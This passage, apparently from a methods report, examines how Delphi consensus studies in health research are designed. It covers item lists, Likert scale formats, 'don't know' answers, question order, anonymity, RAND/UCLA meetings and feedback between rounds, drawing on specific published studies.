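Such rules exclude eccentric proposals, but also anything that only one specialist knows about. An item from the literature can be included with much less support. The resuscitation team kept criteria with limited evidence, so one article could have been enough to include a criterion.

Panels also seem to find it harder to reject a listed item than to accept it. Of the facilities and diagnostics that the Dutch physicians eventually judged necessary, 97% reached consensus in the first rating round. Only 18% of those they judged unnecessary did, and the unnecessary items took 2.45 rounds on average. Veugelers and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to say no. But for 13 of the 22 unnecessary items, the panel agreed only on condition that the function was available in some other way, so part of the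 delay was reasonable because the panel was working out conditions. In the resuscitation study, the panel rejected nothing by consensus until the final meeting, when it rejected only two criteria.

None of this proves that listing an item raises its ratings. Teams list items because earlier researchers thought them important, and the panel may agree with them. To separate the two explanations, a team would have to list the same item for some panellists and leave others to suggest it themselves.

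### Items that arrive late

Items that panellists suggest in the comment box are usually first rated one round later than the listed items. In the resuscitation study, a listed criterion that remained undecided was rated three times, while a proposed one was rated at most twice, the second time by the 18 people at the video meeting. When panellists rated the listed criteria for the second time, they had seen the group's earlier ratings and comments, but there were none yet for the proposed criteria. In the postnatal study, the ten signs that respondents added also first appeared in round two.

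The timing had larger consequences in the pelvic pain study, because an outcome had to reach consensus in round two to stay on the questionnaire. The panel had already rated the listed outcomes once and seen how each group voted, but it was seeing the added outcomes for the first time.

It isn't clear that getting fewer ratings puts late items at a disadvantage. In the resuscitation study, support for every undecided criterion fell at the final meeting, so an extra rating did little to help a criterion pass. Criteria could also pass on their first rating, as 11 of the 16 listed ones (69%) and 3 of the 6 proposed ones (50%) did. With so few criteria, that difference could easily be due to chance. The clearer problem is that a panel has less information when it decides on late items. A team can avoid this by giving those items an extra round, or by collecting all the items before any rating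 starts, as Veugelers and colleagues did.

### Comparisons between lists

The obvious test would be to divide a pool of experts at random, much as Boel and colleagues did to compare invitation policies. Researchers would give half an open first round and half a ready-made list, then compare the items each half finally accepted. Nobody seems to have done this. In 2011, Sinha and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether a supplied list overstates the importance of outcomes that researchers favour. In 2025, Schifano and Niederberger still described the effects of modifying the Delphi method as largely unclear.

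The nearest evidence comes from comparing the items that different sources add to the list. The pelvic pain team noted in its plan, *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set*, that nobody had tested whether adding patient interviews to a literature review changes the final result. The team then interviewed 15 women in Ireland, Sweden and Mexico, who mentioned 23 outcomes. Eight of these were not in the review, and adding them brought the list to 53. The Delphi survey had 205 participants. Four of the eight new outcomes survived all three rounds, but none made it into the final set, which was chosen at a separate meeting. None of the four new outcomes that patients proposed in round one made it into the final set either.

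Remus and colleagues concluded that the interviews did not appear to influence the selection, but the evidence for this is thin. The final set contained only five outcomes, and a random draw of five from the 53 would leave out all eight interview outcomes about 43% of the time. Because of travel problems, only one person attended the final meeting as a patient representative, though five others who came in a different role had also been patients. The survey participants, a much larger group, kept half of the outcomes that the interviews had added.

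Other teams have found larger gaps. For *PAVFCOS* (2025), on a complication of bowel surgery, interviews with 14 patients produced 18 outcomes that the systematic review had missed. This is stronger evidence of gaps in the literature than of any effect on the final result, because a new outcome may matter to few people.

### Making up for the gaps

A systematic search with a full report of its methods deals with some of these faults. Readers can check whether the team picked only the articles it liked, and they can trace each item to its source if the team also publishes its merging decisions. But even a perfect search finds only published work, and the search limits can narrow this further. The resuscitation team, for instance, left out everything not in English.

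Interviews can fill some of the remaining gaps and show the team what words patients use. They take time and money and need ethical approval. Keeley, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *The use of qualitative methods to inform Delphi surveys*, noted that teams had little guidance on how to use them. Interviews seem worthwhile whenever the result affects patients, given how many new outcomes just 14 or 15 of them produced.

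An open question in the first round takes much less work, but how much it adds may depend heavily on how the team asks it. In *International core outcome set for clinical trials of medication review*, 150 people completed a first round with 64 outcomes drawn from articles, trial protocols and interviews, and the team added just one outcome afterwards. In *A Delphi panel to build consensus on assessing disease severity*, which covered a rare metabolic disease, a researcher went through 40 ready-made statements and 15 open questions with each panellist in a recorded call. The answers and comments led to 80 new statements, twice the original number. The rare disease probably had a thinner literature, and the first team had already interviewed patients, so the format can't explain the whole difference. But a busy panellist who has just rated 64 outcomes is unlikely to write much in a comment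 box at the end.

*The COMET Handbook* suggests that teams can ask panellists which few outcomes matter most to them before showing them the list. This order seems better, because the team's wording and choice of topics can't yet influence the answers. As a simple check, any team could also report the share of these answers that were already on its list.

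## Rating items on Likert scales

When a panellist gives the swallowing test a 7, the number records which of nine ordered options came closest to their opinion. It doesn't record how sure they are. A specialist who has read every trial and one who is guessing can both choose 7. (Asking for a probability distribution would show the difference, but it takes more work to answer.)

A panellist's rating also depends on the question. In *The core outcome set for studies on feminizing genital gender-affirming surgery*, the panel first rated the importance of each outcome from 1 to 5. In the second round, it rated how far it agreed that the outcome should be among the ten that researchers always measure. A panellist can think an outcome very important and still leave it out of the top ten, so a drop from 5 to 3 between these rounds doesn't necessarily mean that they changed their mind.

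### Likert's scale and the single item

In 1932, the American psychologist Rensis Likert published a method for measuring attitudes. People responded to a series of statements about one subject by choosing from five options, from strong approval to strong disapproval. Likert scored each response from 1 to 5 and used the total as the measurement, so misreading one statement had little effect on the result.

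Delphi teams borrowed the response options of the Likert scale but usually dropped the total score. If a panellist rates a swallowing test 8 and a rule about night staff 3, the team doesn't add the ratings, because the panel decides on each item separately. Strictly, each question is a Likert-type item, though Delphi papers tend to call it a Likert scale. Because the ratings aren't combined, an error caused by an ambiguous word in one item isn't diluted by the other items.

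### Averaging ordinal ratings

The ratings are ordinal, which means the options have an order but the distances between them are unknown. For example, the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" may be larger or smaller than the step from "neutral" to "agree".

The numbers assigned to the response options can change which item has the higher mean. Suppose five panellists all rate one item 4 out of 5, while a second item gets four 5s and a 1. The means are 4.0 and 4.2, so the second item ranks higher. But perhaps "strongly disagree" is so much worse than "disagree" that it should count as −3 instead of 1. The second item's mean is then 3.4 and it ranks lower, although nobody's opinion has changed. The second item's median is higher than the first's (5 against 4), and it stays higher under any numbering that preserves the order of the options.

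The psychologist S. S. Stevens argued in 1946 that means and standard deviations strictly require equal distances between scale points, and many methodologists still object to calculating them from single Likert-type items. Defenders usually reply that unequal steps rarely distort a mean by much, and that a mean uses information the median discards. In the example, the second item's median of 5 does not show that one panellist strongly disagrees. A mean seems harmless as a description alongside the full spread of ratings, but it is riskier when a tenth of a point decides which outcomes stay on the list.

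The IQR, a common alternative to the standard deviation, is still partly open to this objection. Finding the quartiles requires only the order of the ratings, but subtracting a lower quartile of 4 from an upper quartile of 8 treats the steps between them as equal. Percentage agreement avoids the problem because it is the share of ratings above a cutoff. The study team has to choose the cutoff, and that choice can matter more than the one between mean and median.

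### Five points, nine points and bands

Five-point scales are the most common in health research. Schifano and Niederberger found them in 40% of the studies they reviewed, nine-point scales in 20%, and two-point and seven-point scales in 11% each. None of these studies reported a scale with more than 11 points. A typical five-point scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" with a neutral option in the middle.

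Teams usually divide a nine-point scale into three bands. In the RAND/UCLA method, panellists rate how appropriate a treatment is, with 1–3 meaning inappropriate, 4–6 uncertain and 7–9 appropriate. Teams that choose outcomes for trials often use bands from GRADE, a working group on grading medical evidence. *Harmonisation of Outcome Parameters and Evaluation (HOPE) for actinic keratosis*, a study plan on a skin condition, gives their usual meanings, with 1–3 as of limited importance, 4–6 as important but not critical, and 7–9 as critical.

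Once the team has sorted the ratings into bands, the difference between a 7 and a 9 no longer affects the result. One reason to still offer panellists nine options is that finer ratings can make the feedback more informative, since a panel that gives an item all 7s is less enthusiastic than one that gives it all 9s.

Survey research hasn't settled how many points a Likert scale should have. Remus and colleagues cite one analysis that found nine-point scales the most reliable and another that supported using five. In their own survey on pelvic pain, 64% of the people who commented found the five-point scale easy to use, compared with 51% for the nine-point scale. Some complained that they had to scroll sideways on the screen to see all nine options.

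### The same patients on three scales

Lange, Kopkow and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of different rating scales for the use in Delphi studies*, measured how much the format can matter. They asked patients waiting for a knee replacement at five German hospitals to rate 19 possible goals of the operation, such as less pain or being able to climb stairs. Each patient rated every goal on three scales in one questionnaire, and repeated the whole exercise between two days and two weeks later. The team randomised the order of the scales and of the goals. A hundred patients completed the first questionnaire and 87 completed both. (The abstract says 80, but the text and the tables say 87.)

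The three-point scale had the options "main goal", "secondary goal" and "no goal". The five-point scale had "very important", "somewhat important", "a little important", and two options for goals that a patient didn't expect to reach or that weren't relevant to them. The questionnaire labelled three bands on the nine-point scale, with 7–9 marked as important. A goal passed if at least 75% of the patients chose "main goal", "very important" or a rating from 7 to 9.

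In the first survey, with a threshold of 75%, 14 goals passed on the three-point scale, 6 on the five-point scale and 15 on the nine-point scale. The nine-point scale selected the same goals as the three-point scale, plus physical activity. Quality of life, for example, got 87% on the three-point scale and 98% on the nine-point scale, but just missed the threshold on the five-point scale with 74%. With a threshold of 90%, 4 goals passed on the three-point scale, none on the five-point scale and 11 on the nine-point scale.

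Most of the gap between the five-point and nine-point scales arose because the team counted three of the nine points as agreement but only one of the five. The most common rating on the nine-point scale, presumably 9, made up 64% of all ratings, almost the same as the 65% for "very important" on the five-point scale. The top three points together made up 88%. If only 9s had counted, the two scales would have been about equally strict on average. Lange and colleagues don't report how many goals would have passed under that rule, but the number would probably be much closer to 6 than to 15.

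Only one option on each scale counted toward consensus, so the counting rule doesn't explain the gap between the three-point and five-point scales. "Main goal" received 79% of the ratings. Some patients who chose it apparently considered the goal only "somewhat important" when they had that option.

Patients in the second survey changed 12% of their three-point ratings, 25% of their five-point ratings and 32% of their nine-point ratings, even though nobody had tried to influence them. Most of the nine-point changes stayed within a band, and only 9% crossed from one band to another. If a third of the nine-point ratings in a Delphi study change between rounds, the team therefore can't assume that feedback caused all the changes.

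These raters were patients describing their own hopes for an operation, and they received no feedback, so the experiment isn't a Delphi study. Experts who see each other's ratings and arguments might move closer together on every scale, or further apart. The team also planned the study to measure reliability and made comparing the scales a main aim only during the analysis, so it calls those results exploratory. But the effect of counting one option or three is arithmetic, so it would apply to experts as well.

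### Two trials with Delphi panels

Two teams have randomly assigned the members of real panels to different scales. De Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Delphi procedure in core outcome set development*, compared three points with nine among 57 panellists who were choosing outcomes for trials on skin damage from incontinence. Remus and colleagues gave half of their 205 participants a five-point scale and half a nine-point scale, and counted both 4 and 5 as agreement on the five-point scale. The table shows the first-round results of both trials next to those of the knee patients:

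| Study | Scale | Points that count as agreement | Items that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lange and colleagues | Three-point | 1 of 3 | 14 of 19 |
| | Five-point | 1 of 5 | 6 of 19 |
| | Nine-point | 3 of 9 | 15 of 19 |
| De Meyer and colleagues | Three-point | 1 of 3 | 13 of 58 |
| | Nine-point | 3 of 9 | 24 of 58 |
| Remus and colleagues | Five-point | 2 of 5 | 41 of 53 |
| | Nine-point | 3 of 9 | 29 of 53 |

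The five-point scale was stricter than the nine-point scale for the knee patients, where one of its five points counted, and more lenient for the pelvic pain panel, where two did. Three points counted on the nine-point scale each time. In both studies, more items passed on the scale where the larger share of points counted.

The result from De Meyer and colleagues needs another explanation, because a third of the options counted as critical on both scales (one of three and three of nine). The labels may partly explain it. According to the project's main report, *Core Outcome Set in incontinence-associated dermatitis Research (CONSIDER)*, every option on the three-point scale had a label, and the middle one was "important but not critical". The nine-point scale had labels only at its ends. A panellist who thought an outcome important but not critical could have given it a 7 without knowing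 that the team would count this as critical. The knee patients saw labels on all three bands, and for them the two scales selected almost the same goals. Chance may also have contributed to De Meyer's result, because the two groups had only 28 and 29 members, and a few generous raters can raise the percentages for dozens of outcomes at once.

De Meyer and colleagues suggest using the nine-point scale to inform a later discussion and the three-point scale for the final decision, which seems sensible because panellists should know what effect their final vote will have. Remus and colleagues lean towards the five-point scale, partly because all five outcomes in their final set had passed all three rounds on it, whereas only four had on the nine-point scale. But 24 outcomes passed all three rounds on the five-point scale and only 11 on the nine-point scale, and the longer list was more likely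 to include whatever a later meeting chose.

### The midpoint

Schifano and Niederberger found that 79% of the studies they reviewed used a scale with an odd number of points, which has a midpoint. A panellist may choose 3 on a five-point scale because the arguments balance, because the answer depends on the ward, or because they don't know. Remus and colleagues labelled their midpoint as being unsure whether the outcome was important, and some participants said they didn't understand it. The researchers suspect that confused participants chose a neighbouring rating instead. The rating just above the midpoint counted as agreement on the five-point scale (a 4) but not on the nine-point scale (a 6).

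A team can remove the midpoint to make panellists take a side. Fleseriu, Biller and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus on biomarker utility for ACTH-dependent Cushing syndrome*, used a six-point scale with three levels of agreement and three of disagreement. In the analysis, however, they treated "slightly agree" and "slightly disagree" as neutral, which in effect restored the midpoint. A panellist who slightly agreed with a statement therefore made it harder for that statement to reach the 70% it needed.

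### "Don't know" and the denominator

Suppose 12 of 20 panellists agree with an item, 3 disagree and 5 don't know enough to judge it. If the 5 choose the midpoint, agreement is 12 of 20, or 60%. If the questionnaire has a "don't know" option and the team leaves those answers out, agreement is 12 of 15, or 80%. If consensus requires 75% agreement, the item fails in the first case and passes in the second. Leaving out the "don't know" answers shrinks the denominator just as dropouts do, although these 5 are still on the panel.

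Fleseriu and colleagues left out everyone who chose "insufficient expertise" or "do not wish to answer". The incontinence study did the same with panellists who answered that they didn't know the outcome. Leaving people out can change which outcomes pass, as CONSIDER's table of ratings shows. Of the 24 panellists who rated bullae (large blisters) on the nine-point scale, 17 called them critical. That is 71%, just above the required 70%, but counting the 4 others who answered "don't know" would lower it to 61%. Counting the "don't know" answers for every outcome would cut the number that pass from 24 to 16 on the nine-point scale and from 13 to 10 on the three-point scale.

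To stay in the study, an outcome had to pass on both scales. Two of the five outcomes in the final set, patient satisfaction and erosion of the skin, would have failed if the "don't know" answers had been included. Erosion might still have reached the final set, because the team later merged it with two similar outcomes that would have passed even then.

Leaving these answers out is usually reasonable, since a person who doesn't recognise an outcome has no opinion about its importance. But 71% then means 71% of those who felt able to answer, and readers need to know how many didn't. Only 20% of the studies in Schifano and Niederberger's review reported offering an option for panellists who felt unable to answer. Without one, panellists have to guess, choose the midpoint or, if the software allows it, skip the item.

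### Long and abstract statements

The wording of an item can also push ratings towards the middle. Markmann, Spickermann and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the question formulation in Delphi‐like surveys*, analysed 32,000 observations and found that longer and more abstract statements received less extreme and less varied ratings. The observations came from 33 Delphi studies with almost 2,000 experts, according to Steinbeis-SIBE's *meta study on the delphi method published*.

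How this affects the result depends on the consensus rule. A vague statement is more likely to reach consensus if the rule requires a small IQR, because ratings bunched around the middle look like agreement, and less likely if 75% of the panel must choose a high rating. The studies were about future developments, so the size of the effect may differ for clinical recommendations. Difficult topics may also need longer statements, in which case some of the caution would be due to the topic. Schifano and Niederberger pass on a recommendation from futures research to keep items under about 25 words. *The COMET Handbook* adds that even health professionals seem to prefer lay terms to technical ones, though its evidence is anecdotal.

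### The order of the items

*Impact of question order on prioritisation of outcomes* (Brookes, Chalmers and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of question order in a Delphi survey about surgery for oesophageal cancer. The questionnaire had a block of 30 clinical outcomes and a block of 38 patient-reported outcomes about quality of life after leaving hospital. The team randomly chose which block each person saw first. In total, 116 patients and 71 health professionals responded, rating the outcomes from 1 to 9.

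The typical patient rated 66% of the patient-reported outcomes as essential (7 to 9) when these came first, and about 90% when they came after the clinical outcomes. For clinical outcomes, the figure was 97% in either position. Perhaps patients who have just rated many clinical outcomes highly keep giving high ratings. The professionals rated more clinical outcomes as essential when these came last (78% against 67%), but that difference could be due to chance.

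Order also affected which items stayed on the list. Based on the patients' ratings, 18 of the 68 items were kept under one order but not the other, compared with 20 based on the professionals' ratings. Chance explains some of this, since the resampling by Manyara and colleagues suggests that any two random groups of 30 to 60 people will disagree about some items. But chance is a poor explanation for the patient-reported outcomes. Based on the patients' ratings, 16 of these outcomes were kept only when they came last, and none were kept only when they came first.

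The order may also affect who is on the panel. Among the professionals, 83% returned the questionnaire that began with patient-reported outcomes and 65% returned the one that began with clinical outcomes, even though the team sent reminders only to the second group.

The incontinence study listed its outcomes alphabetically so that their order wouldn't give any of them extra weight. This keeps the team from putting its favourites first, but every panellist still sees the same order, so any effect of order biases all their ratings in the same way. Randomising the order for each panellist spreads the effect over the items. *A core outcome set for the wellbeing of healthcare professionals* did this, but only 2% of the studies reviewed by Schifano and Niederberger reported randomising any part of the questionnaire. A fully shuffled questionnaire also jumps between topics, which goes against the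 usual advice to group related questions. Brookes and colleagues recommend at least randomising the order of the blocks, which keeps related items together.

### Satisficing in long questionnaires

To answer an item properly, a panellist has to understand it, recall what they know, weigh it up and choose a rating. Survey researchers call it satisficing when someone does some of this carelessly or not at all and gives an easy answer. Panellists are probably more tempted to do this when the questionnaire is longer. In the review by Schifano and Niederberger, the median first round with closed questions had 45 items and the longest had 525. At half a minute per item, the median round would take about 23 minutes and the longest more than four hours.

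Satisficing can bias the result in different directions, depending on its form. A tired panellist who keeps choosing the midpoint lowers the percentage agreement. One who chooses "don't know" may be left out of the denominator, while one who copies the majority answer from the feedback adds support to the view already ahead. Schifano and Niederberger warn that, in the worst case, a panel's consensus reflects shared ignorance.

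It is unclear how common this is on Delphi panels. Experts may think harder about questions in their own field than the public does about an opinion poll, but they are also busy, and many answer without pay. Teams that randomise item order could look for signs of fatigue by comparing the ratings an item receives near the start of the questionnaire with those near the end.

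## Anonymity and designs that give part of it up

In the swallowing example, panellist A objected that many wards have nobody trained to do the test at night. The other six specialists didn't know whether the objection came from a nurse on a small ward or the president of a national stroke society, so they had to judge it on its content. But they couldn't ask A which wards have this problem.

### Who knows what

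A study team may call its study anonymous because panellists don't know who else is on the panel, because they can't tell who gave which rating, or because even the team can't match ratings to people. One of these can be true without the others. Seven specialists in a meeting room know who is on the panel, but if they vote with keypads, they can't see who gave an item a 2.

Most Delphi teams hide names and individual ratings from the other panellists but keep a record of who said what. Researchers often call this quasi-anonymity, though the terms vary. *Defining and measuring multimorbidity in primary care in Singapore* calls it "pseudo-anonymity". *A framework for designing medical devices resilient to low-resource settings* calls a study "blinded" if the investigators know who answered, and contrasts this with an "anonymous" one. A reader who sees "anonymous" in an abstract therefore can't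 be sure whether the team knew who gave which answers.

Teams keep the record so they can send reminders only to people who haven't answered and show panellists their own earlier ratings next to the group's. They can also check whether the people who dropped out had rated items differently, which was impossible in the gadolinium study.

A researcher who knows that a comment came from a famous professor may be less willing to cut it from the summary. In the Singapore study, only the person who sent the invitations and reminders knew who the respondents were. For *Developing a socio-ecological framework for promoting physical activity*, the team gave each expert a personal survey link, stored names separately from answers, and removed identifying details from comments before circulating them. Khodyakov and colleagues note that some software can hide identities from the staff altogether.

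### When panellists can guess the names

Suppose panellist E had written, "In our trial, nurses did the test in three minutes." If only one group had run such a trial, the other specialists would know who E was, or at least where E worked. The team could delete the sentence, but the panel would then lose a piece of evidence.

Panellists can more easily guess who gave an answer in a small field, where specialists have often heard each other's opinions at conferences. Feedback can also identify people if the team reports it by group. For example, when a panel includes only one patient, the patients' median is that person's rating. *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned* (2026) adds that panellists may still defer to authority in an anonymous study if they can see each other's institutions.

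Publication can also reveal who was on a panel and how they voted. In their guide to reporting consensus studies, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (2024), Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues warn that a description of a small panel can identify its members. Many teams also publish a list of the panellists, and some make them co-authors. A list doesn't normally show who gave which rating, but it does when the vote is unanimous. In the sleepiness study by Steier and colleagues, all ten voters are named as authors, so readers know how each of them voted on any statement that all ten endorsed.

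A list of panellists' names published after the last round can't affect who defers to whom during the study, though panellists who expect it may already be thinking about how the result will look next to their name. Under the plan in *Developing a set of key principles for care planning*, a study of care homes, panellists decide after the second round whether they want to be named.

### The argument for hiding names

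*An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* gives the usual purpose of anonymity as removing the effects of prestige, social dominance and subgroups. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. In open discussion, people defer to those with higher status.
2. Dominant speakers sway the group whether or not they are right.
3. People defend a position once they have taken it in public.
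4. Hiding names removes these pressures and leaves the arguments in place.

If all four are true, a panel that exchanges arguments anonymously should judge them more on their merits. Most of the evidence comes from social psychology experiments, not Delphi panels.

There is fairly direct evidence that groups defer to status. In 1954, the American psychologist Paul Torrance reported giving a short arithmetic puzzle to three-man bomber crews. The crews adopted the right answer more than nine times in ten when the pilot had it, but only about six times in ten when the gunner, who had the lowest status, had it.

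In a 2009 study by Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff, small groups of students solved maths problems together. Students with more dominant personalities had more influence, and the other students overestimated their competence. The groups nearly always settled on the first answer anyone suggested.

The third premise is only partly right. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard reported an experiment in which students compared the lengths of lines while the rest of their group gave wrong answers. Students who had written down their own answer first were much less likely to switch to the wrong one. But it made little difference whether they signed the sheet and handed it in or expected to throw it away. People may therefore stick to a position mainly because they have committed themselves to it, whether or not anyone else knows. Delphi panellists also write down a rating before they see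 anyone else's, so hiding their names may not make them much more willing to change it. (In the experiment, of course, the students who stuck to their answers were usually right.)

The same experiment tested part of the fourth premise. Some students sat face to face with the group, while others answered anonymously by pressing a button in a booth. The students in the booths followed the wrong majority less often, but still fairly often, so anonymity seems to reduce the pressure to conform without removing it.

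The participants were students and airmen working on problems with a known answer. Experts may be harder to sway on questions in their own field, or they may be easier, since a young surgeon who contradicts a senior colleague in a meeting may later need a reference from them.

Hiding names probably also weakens some arguments. A's objection about night staff is more credible from someone who works nights on a stroke ward than from someone who heard about it, so the name, or at least the job, is part of the evidence. Patients and caregivers seem to feel this too. ExpertLens, an online system developed at RAND, gives panellists codes that can show which group they belong to. In a 2019 evaluation that Khodyakov and colleagues describe, members of a panel that included patients and caregivers wanted to know more about one another. They suggested profiles with details such as a patient's age,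 stage of disease and location, which could be enough to identify someone with a rare disease.

Labelling comments by group may bring back some deference to status. Khodyakov and colleagues mention research suggesting that laypeople on mixed panels are more likely to change their answers after seeing the experts' views. This could be deference, or the experts may have had better arguments.

### Objections to anonymity

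Logullo and colleagues point out that nobody can hold panellists accountable for anonymous votes. Sinha and colleagues list this among the standard criticisms of the Delphi method, and Harold Sackman included it in his broader attack on the method in 1975. A panellist who wants to protect a profitable operation can rate every alternative a 1 without having to defend this to colleagues. With quasi-anonymity, the study team could at least notice the pattern, but it would need a rule for handling such ratings, preferably one written before seeing any.

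Anonymous panellists may also put in less effort. In experiments published in 1979, Bibb Latané and colleagues found that people clapped and shouted less loudly in a group than alone. A follow-up study found that this largely stopped when people believed the researchers could measure how much noise each of them made. If the same holds for questionnaires, quasi-anonymity should prevent much of the loss, provided the panellists know that the team can see each person's answers.

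A more serious problem is that panellists can't question a claim directly. Someone who doubts that a nurse can do the swallowing test in a few minutes can say so in a comment, but E won't see it until the next round, weeks later, and the team may have shortened the comment by then. If the study ends after two rounds, E never gets to reply. This problem comes from the lack of discussion, and a team can allow discussion without revealing names. On ExpertLens, panellists post on a moderated online board under their codes and can answer each other over several days.

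A panellist can feel pressure from a majority without knowing who is in it. Seeing a median of 8 may make someone who gave a 3 uncomfortable. The next section covers how often such feedback changes ratings.

### The RAND/UCLA method

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed their appropriateness method in the 1980s to find out how often doctors perform operations on patients who don't need them. It is probably the best-known Delphi design that includes a meeting. Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001), in *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, describe the procedure:

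1. **Literature review.** The team summarises the evidence on a treatment and lists the kinds of patient who might receive it, sorted by symptoms, medical history and test results. Each kind of patient is an item. Lists have ranged from about 200 items to more than 3,000.
2. **Private rating.** Panellists read the review and rate every item at home from 1 to 9, according to whether the expected benefits outweigh the harms. They must ignore cost. At this point they usually don't know who the other panellists are.
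3. **Moderated discussion.** The panel meets for one or two days. Each panellist gets a sheet that shows how many people chose each rating and marks that panellist's own. The moderator concentrates on items with widely spread ratings and tries to find out whether people really disagree or have understood the item differently. The panel can also change the list and the definitions.
4. **Private re-rating.** After discussing each part of the list, panellists rate all its items again individually, including those on which they haven't changed their minds.

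The team then uses the median and a rule for disagreement, which a later section explains, to classify the treatment for each kind of patient as appropriate, uncertain or inappropriate. Panellists don't have to agree, and Fitch and colleagues say the method shouldn't really count as a consensus method, since it is meant to detect agreement rather than produce it.

Both sets of ratings stay hidden from the other panellists, so someone can agree with a senior surgeon in the meeting and still give a rating of 3. But the panellists are not anonymous to each other. They sit behind name cards, and Fitch and colleagues recommend a group dinner the evening before. Anyone who argues for a position does so in front of the others, and high-status or talkative panellists can influence the rest, as in any other meeting.

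The moderator can also see who gave which rating. Fitch and colleagues suggest numbering the panellists and seating them in that order, which makes it easy to match each person to their ratings on a sheet that shows everyone's. A moderator could use this to make sure that a lone dissenter is heard, but could also misuse it to pressure that person.

Fitch and colleagues believe that effective leadership can largely control the bias in a face-to-face group. They may be right, but they are promoting their own method, and they support the claim with a 1994 paper whose lead author also co-wrote the manual. Relying on the leader also makes the result depend on one person's skill, which readers of the published study cannot judge.

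Studies that use the method's name don't always include the meeting. Sparks, Klamerus and colleagues (2022), in *Planning and Reporting Effective Web-Based RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Panels*, reviewed 12 studies that ran the method online. Only five carried out the full process. Five gave panellists no feedback between ratings, and six either had no discussion or didn't report one.

### Live final votes

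Other teams run anonymous questionnaires first and hold a meeting only for the last vote. McPherson and colleagues did this in their resuscitation study so that panellists could debate the criteria still undecided after the questionnaires. Panellists learned who the others were when the video meeting began, but they voted anonymously through polling software.

In the debate, panellists argued that different observers would score some checklist criteria differently, and that good instructions from an emergency dispatcher might make up for a bystander's lack of training. Support for the undecided criteria fell at the meeting. These arguments may explain the fall, but so may the drop from 48 voters to 18.

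The sleepiness study put more pressure on dissenters. Its ten panellists met on Zoom for two days, with the two co-chairs as moderators, and voted by anonymous poll. If a statement fell short of the required 80% agreement, the panel discussed it, revised it and voted again until they passed or dropped it. Suppose seven of the ten support a statement. Everyone knows that it needs one more vote, and although the poll is anonymous, the people who have just spoken against the statement are probably among the three who oppose it. Any of the three can easily pass it by switching to "agree with reservation", which counts as agreement.

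Steier and colleagues report that agreement rose gradually as they revised the statements. Better wording could explain the whole increase, but readers can't tell from the published percentages whether any panelists gave in to pressure. A limit on votes per statement would have reduced that pressure, as would a moderator who had no vote.

The table compares what each design keeps secret:

| Design | Do panellists know who is on the panel? | Do they know who gave which rating? | Does the study team know? |
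|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires, quasi-anonymous | No | No | Yes |
| Questionnaires, names hidden by software | No | No | No |
| RAND/UCLA, first rating | Usually not | No | Yes |
| RAND/UCLA, rating after the discussion | Yes | Only what people reveal | Yes |
| Live vote by anonymous poll | Yes | Only what people reveal | Depends on the software |

The nominal group technique is close to the last row, except that its members know from the start who else is taking part.

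### Anonymous rounds compared with meetings

Agreement tends to rise after a RAND/UCLA meeting. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* compared one panel's ratings over the two rounds. Most verdicts on appropriateness stayed the same, but a significant number moved from equivocal to a clear answer. The study had no second panel that re-rated the items without meeting, so it can't show whether the discussion caused the change or whether seeing the first-round ratings would have been enough.

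A larger experiment included such a panel. According to the grant description on Grantome, a database of research funding, the plan was to hold three meetings and one multi-round mail survey for each of two medical procedures, using experts from a common pool. The researchers studied hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation, which restores blood flow to the heart. They used kappa to measure how well the mail panels' verdicts matched those of the meetings. Kappa is 0 when verdicts match no better than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. The match was moderate to substantial (by the usual labels, a kappa between about 0.4 and 0.8), which is roughly how well the meetings matched each other.

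This suggests that skipping the meeting often changes the result little more than choosing different panellists would. But each procedure had only one mail panel, and close agreement between panels doesn't show that their ratings are right. The mail panels were also both anonymous and without live discussion, so if anonymity improved the ratings and losing the discussion made them worse, the two effects could have cancelled out.

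There is less evidence on the nominal group technique. In 2006, a British team led by Andrew Hutchings compared small nominal groups with a postal Delphi survey on treatments for conditions such as chronic back pain. The nominal groups agreed more closely, while the Delphi ratings were more reliable. But the Delphi panel was much larger, and larger panels give more stable averages in any format, so the study doesn't show that anonymity made the ratings more reliable.

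Meetings have a clearer disadvantage in participation. Khodyakov and colleagues describe them as costly, hard to schedule and usually limited to 18 people. In the resuscitation study, the number of participants fell by 23% between the two questionnaires and by 63% between the second questionnaire and the video meeting. The first questionnaire had seven respondents who weren't registered clinicians, a group meant to represent people such as dispatchers and community first responders. Four such people answered the second questionnaire, but none came to the meeting, so nobody from this group voted on the final version of a checklist that some of them might have to use. Their absence could be chance, since a random 18 of the 48 would leave out all four about 14% of the time. They may also have had less flexible jobs, or been reluctant to argue with doctors on a video call.

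None of these comparisons isolates the effect of hiding names. A team could test it by randomly assigning panellists to two online discussions with the same items, moderator and deadlines, one showing real names and the other showing codes. Systems like ExpertLens would make this fairly easy.

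## Feedback between rounds and why ratings change

In the swallowing example, panellist B gave the item a 4 in round one. Suppose that four of the seven specialists are doctors and three are nurses. If the study team used every common kind of feedback, B's sheet for round two might look like this:

| Part of the sheet | What B sees |
|---|---|
| Item | Every patient admitted with a stroke should have a swallowing test before eating or drinking. |
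| Your rating in round one | 4 |
| Median and quartiles | Median 6, quartiles 4 and 8 |
| All ratings | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 8, 9 |
| Medians by profession | Doctors 5, nurses 8 |
| Comments | "A nurse can do this in a few minutes." "Many wards have nobody trained to do it at night." |
| Your new rating | 1 to 9 |

Schifano and Niederberger found that 93% of the health studies they reviewed gave panellists a result or summary for the whole group, but only 46% reported showing panellists their own earlier answers, and 6% split the results by subgroup. The 93% covers both statistics and summaries of comments, so it isn't clear how many panels saw any comments.

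The choice of statistic can change how a panellist understands the group's views. If B saw only the median of 6, B might assume that most colleagues were mildly in favour. The full list of ratings shows that only one person gave a 6, while three gave 4 or less and three gave 8 or more.

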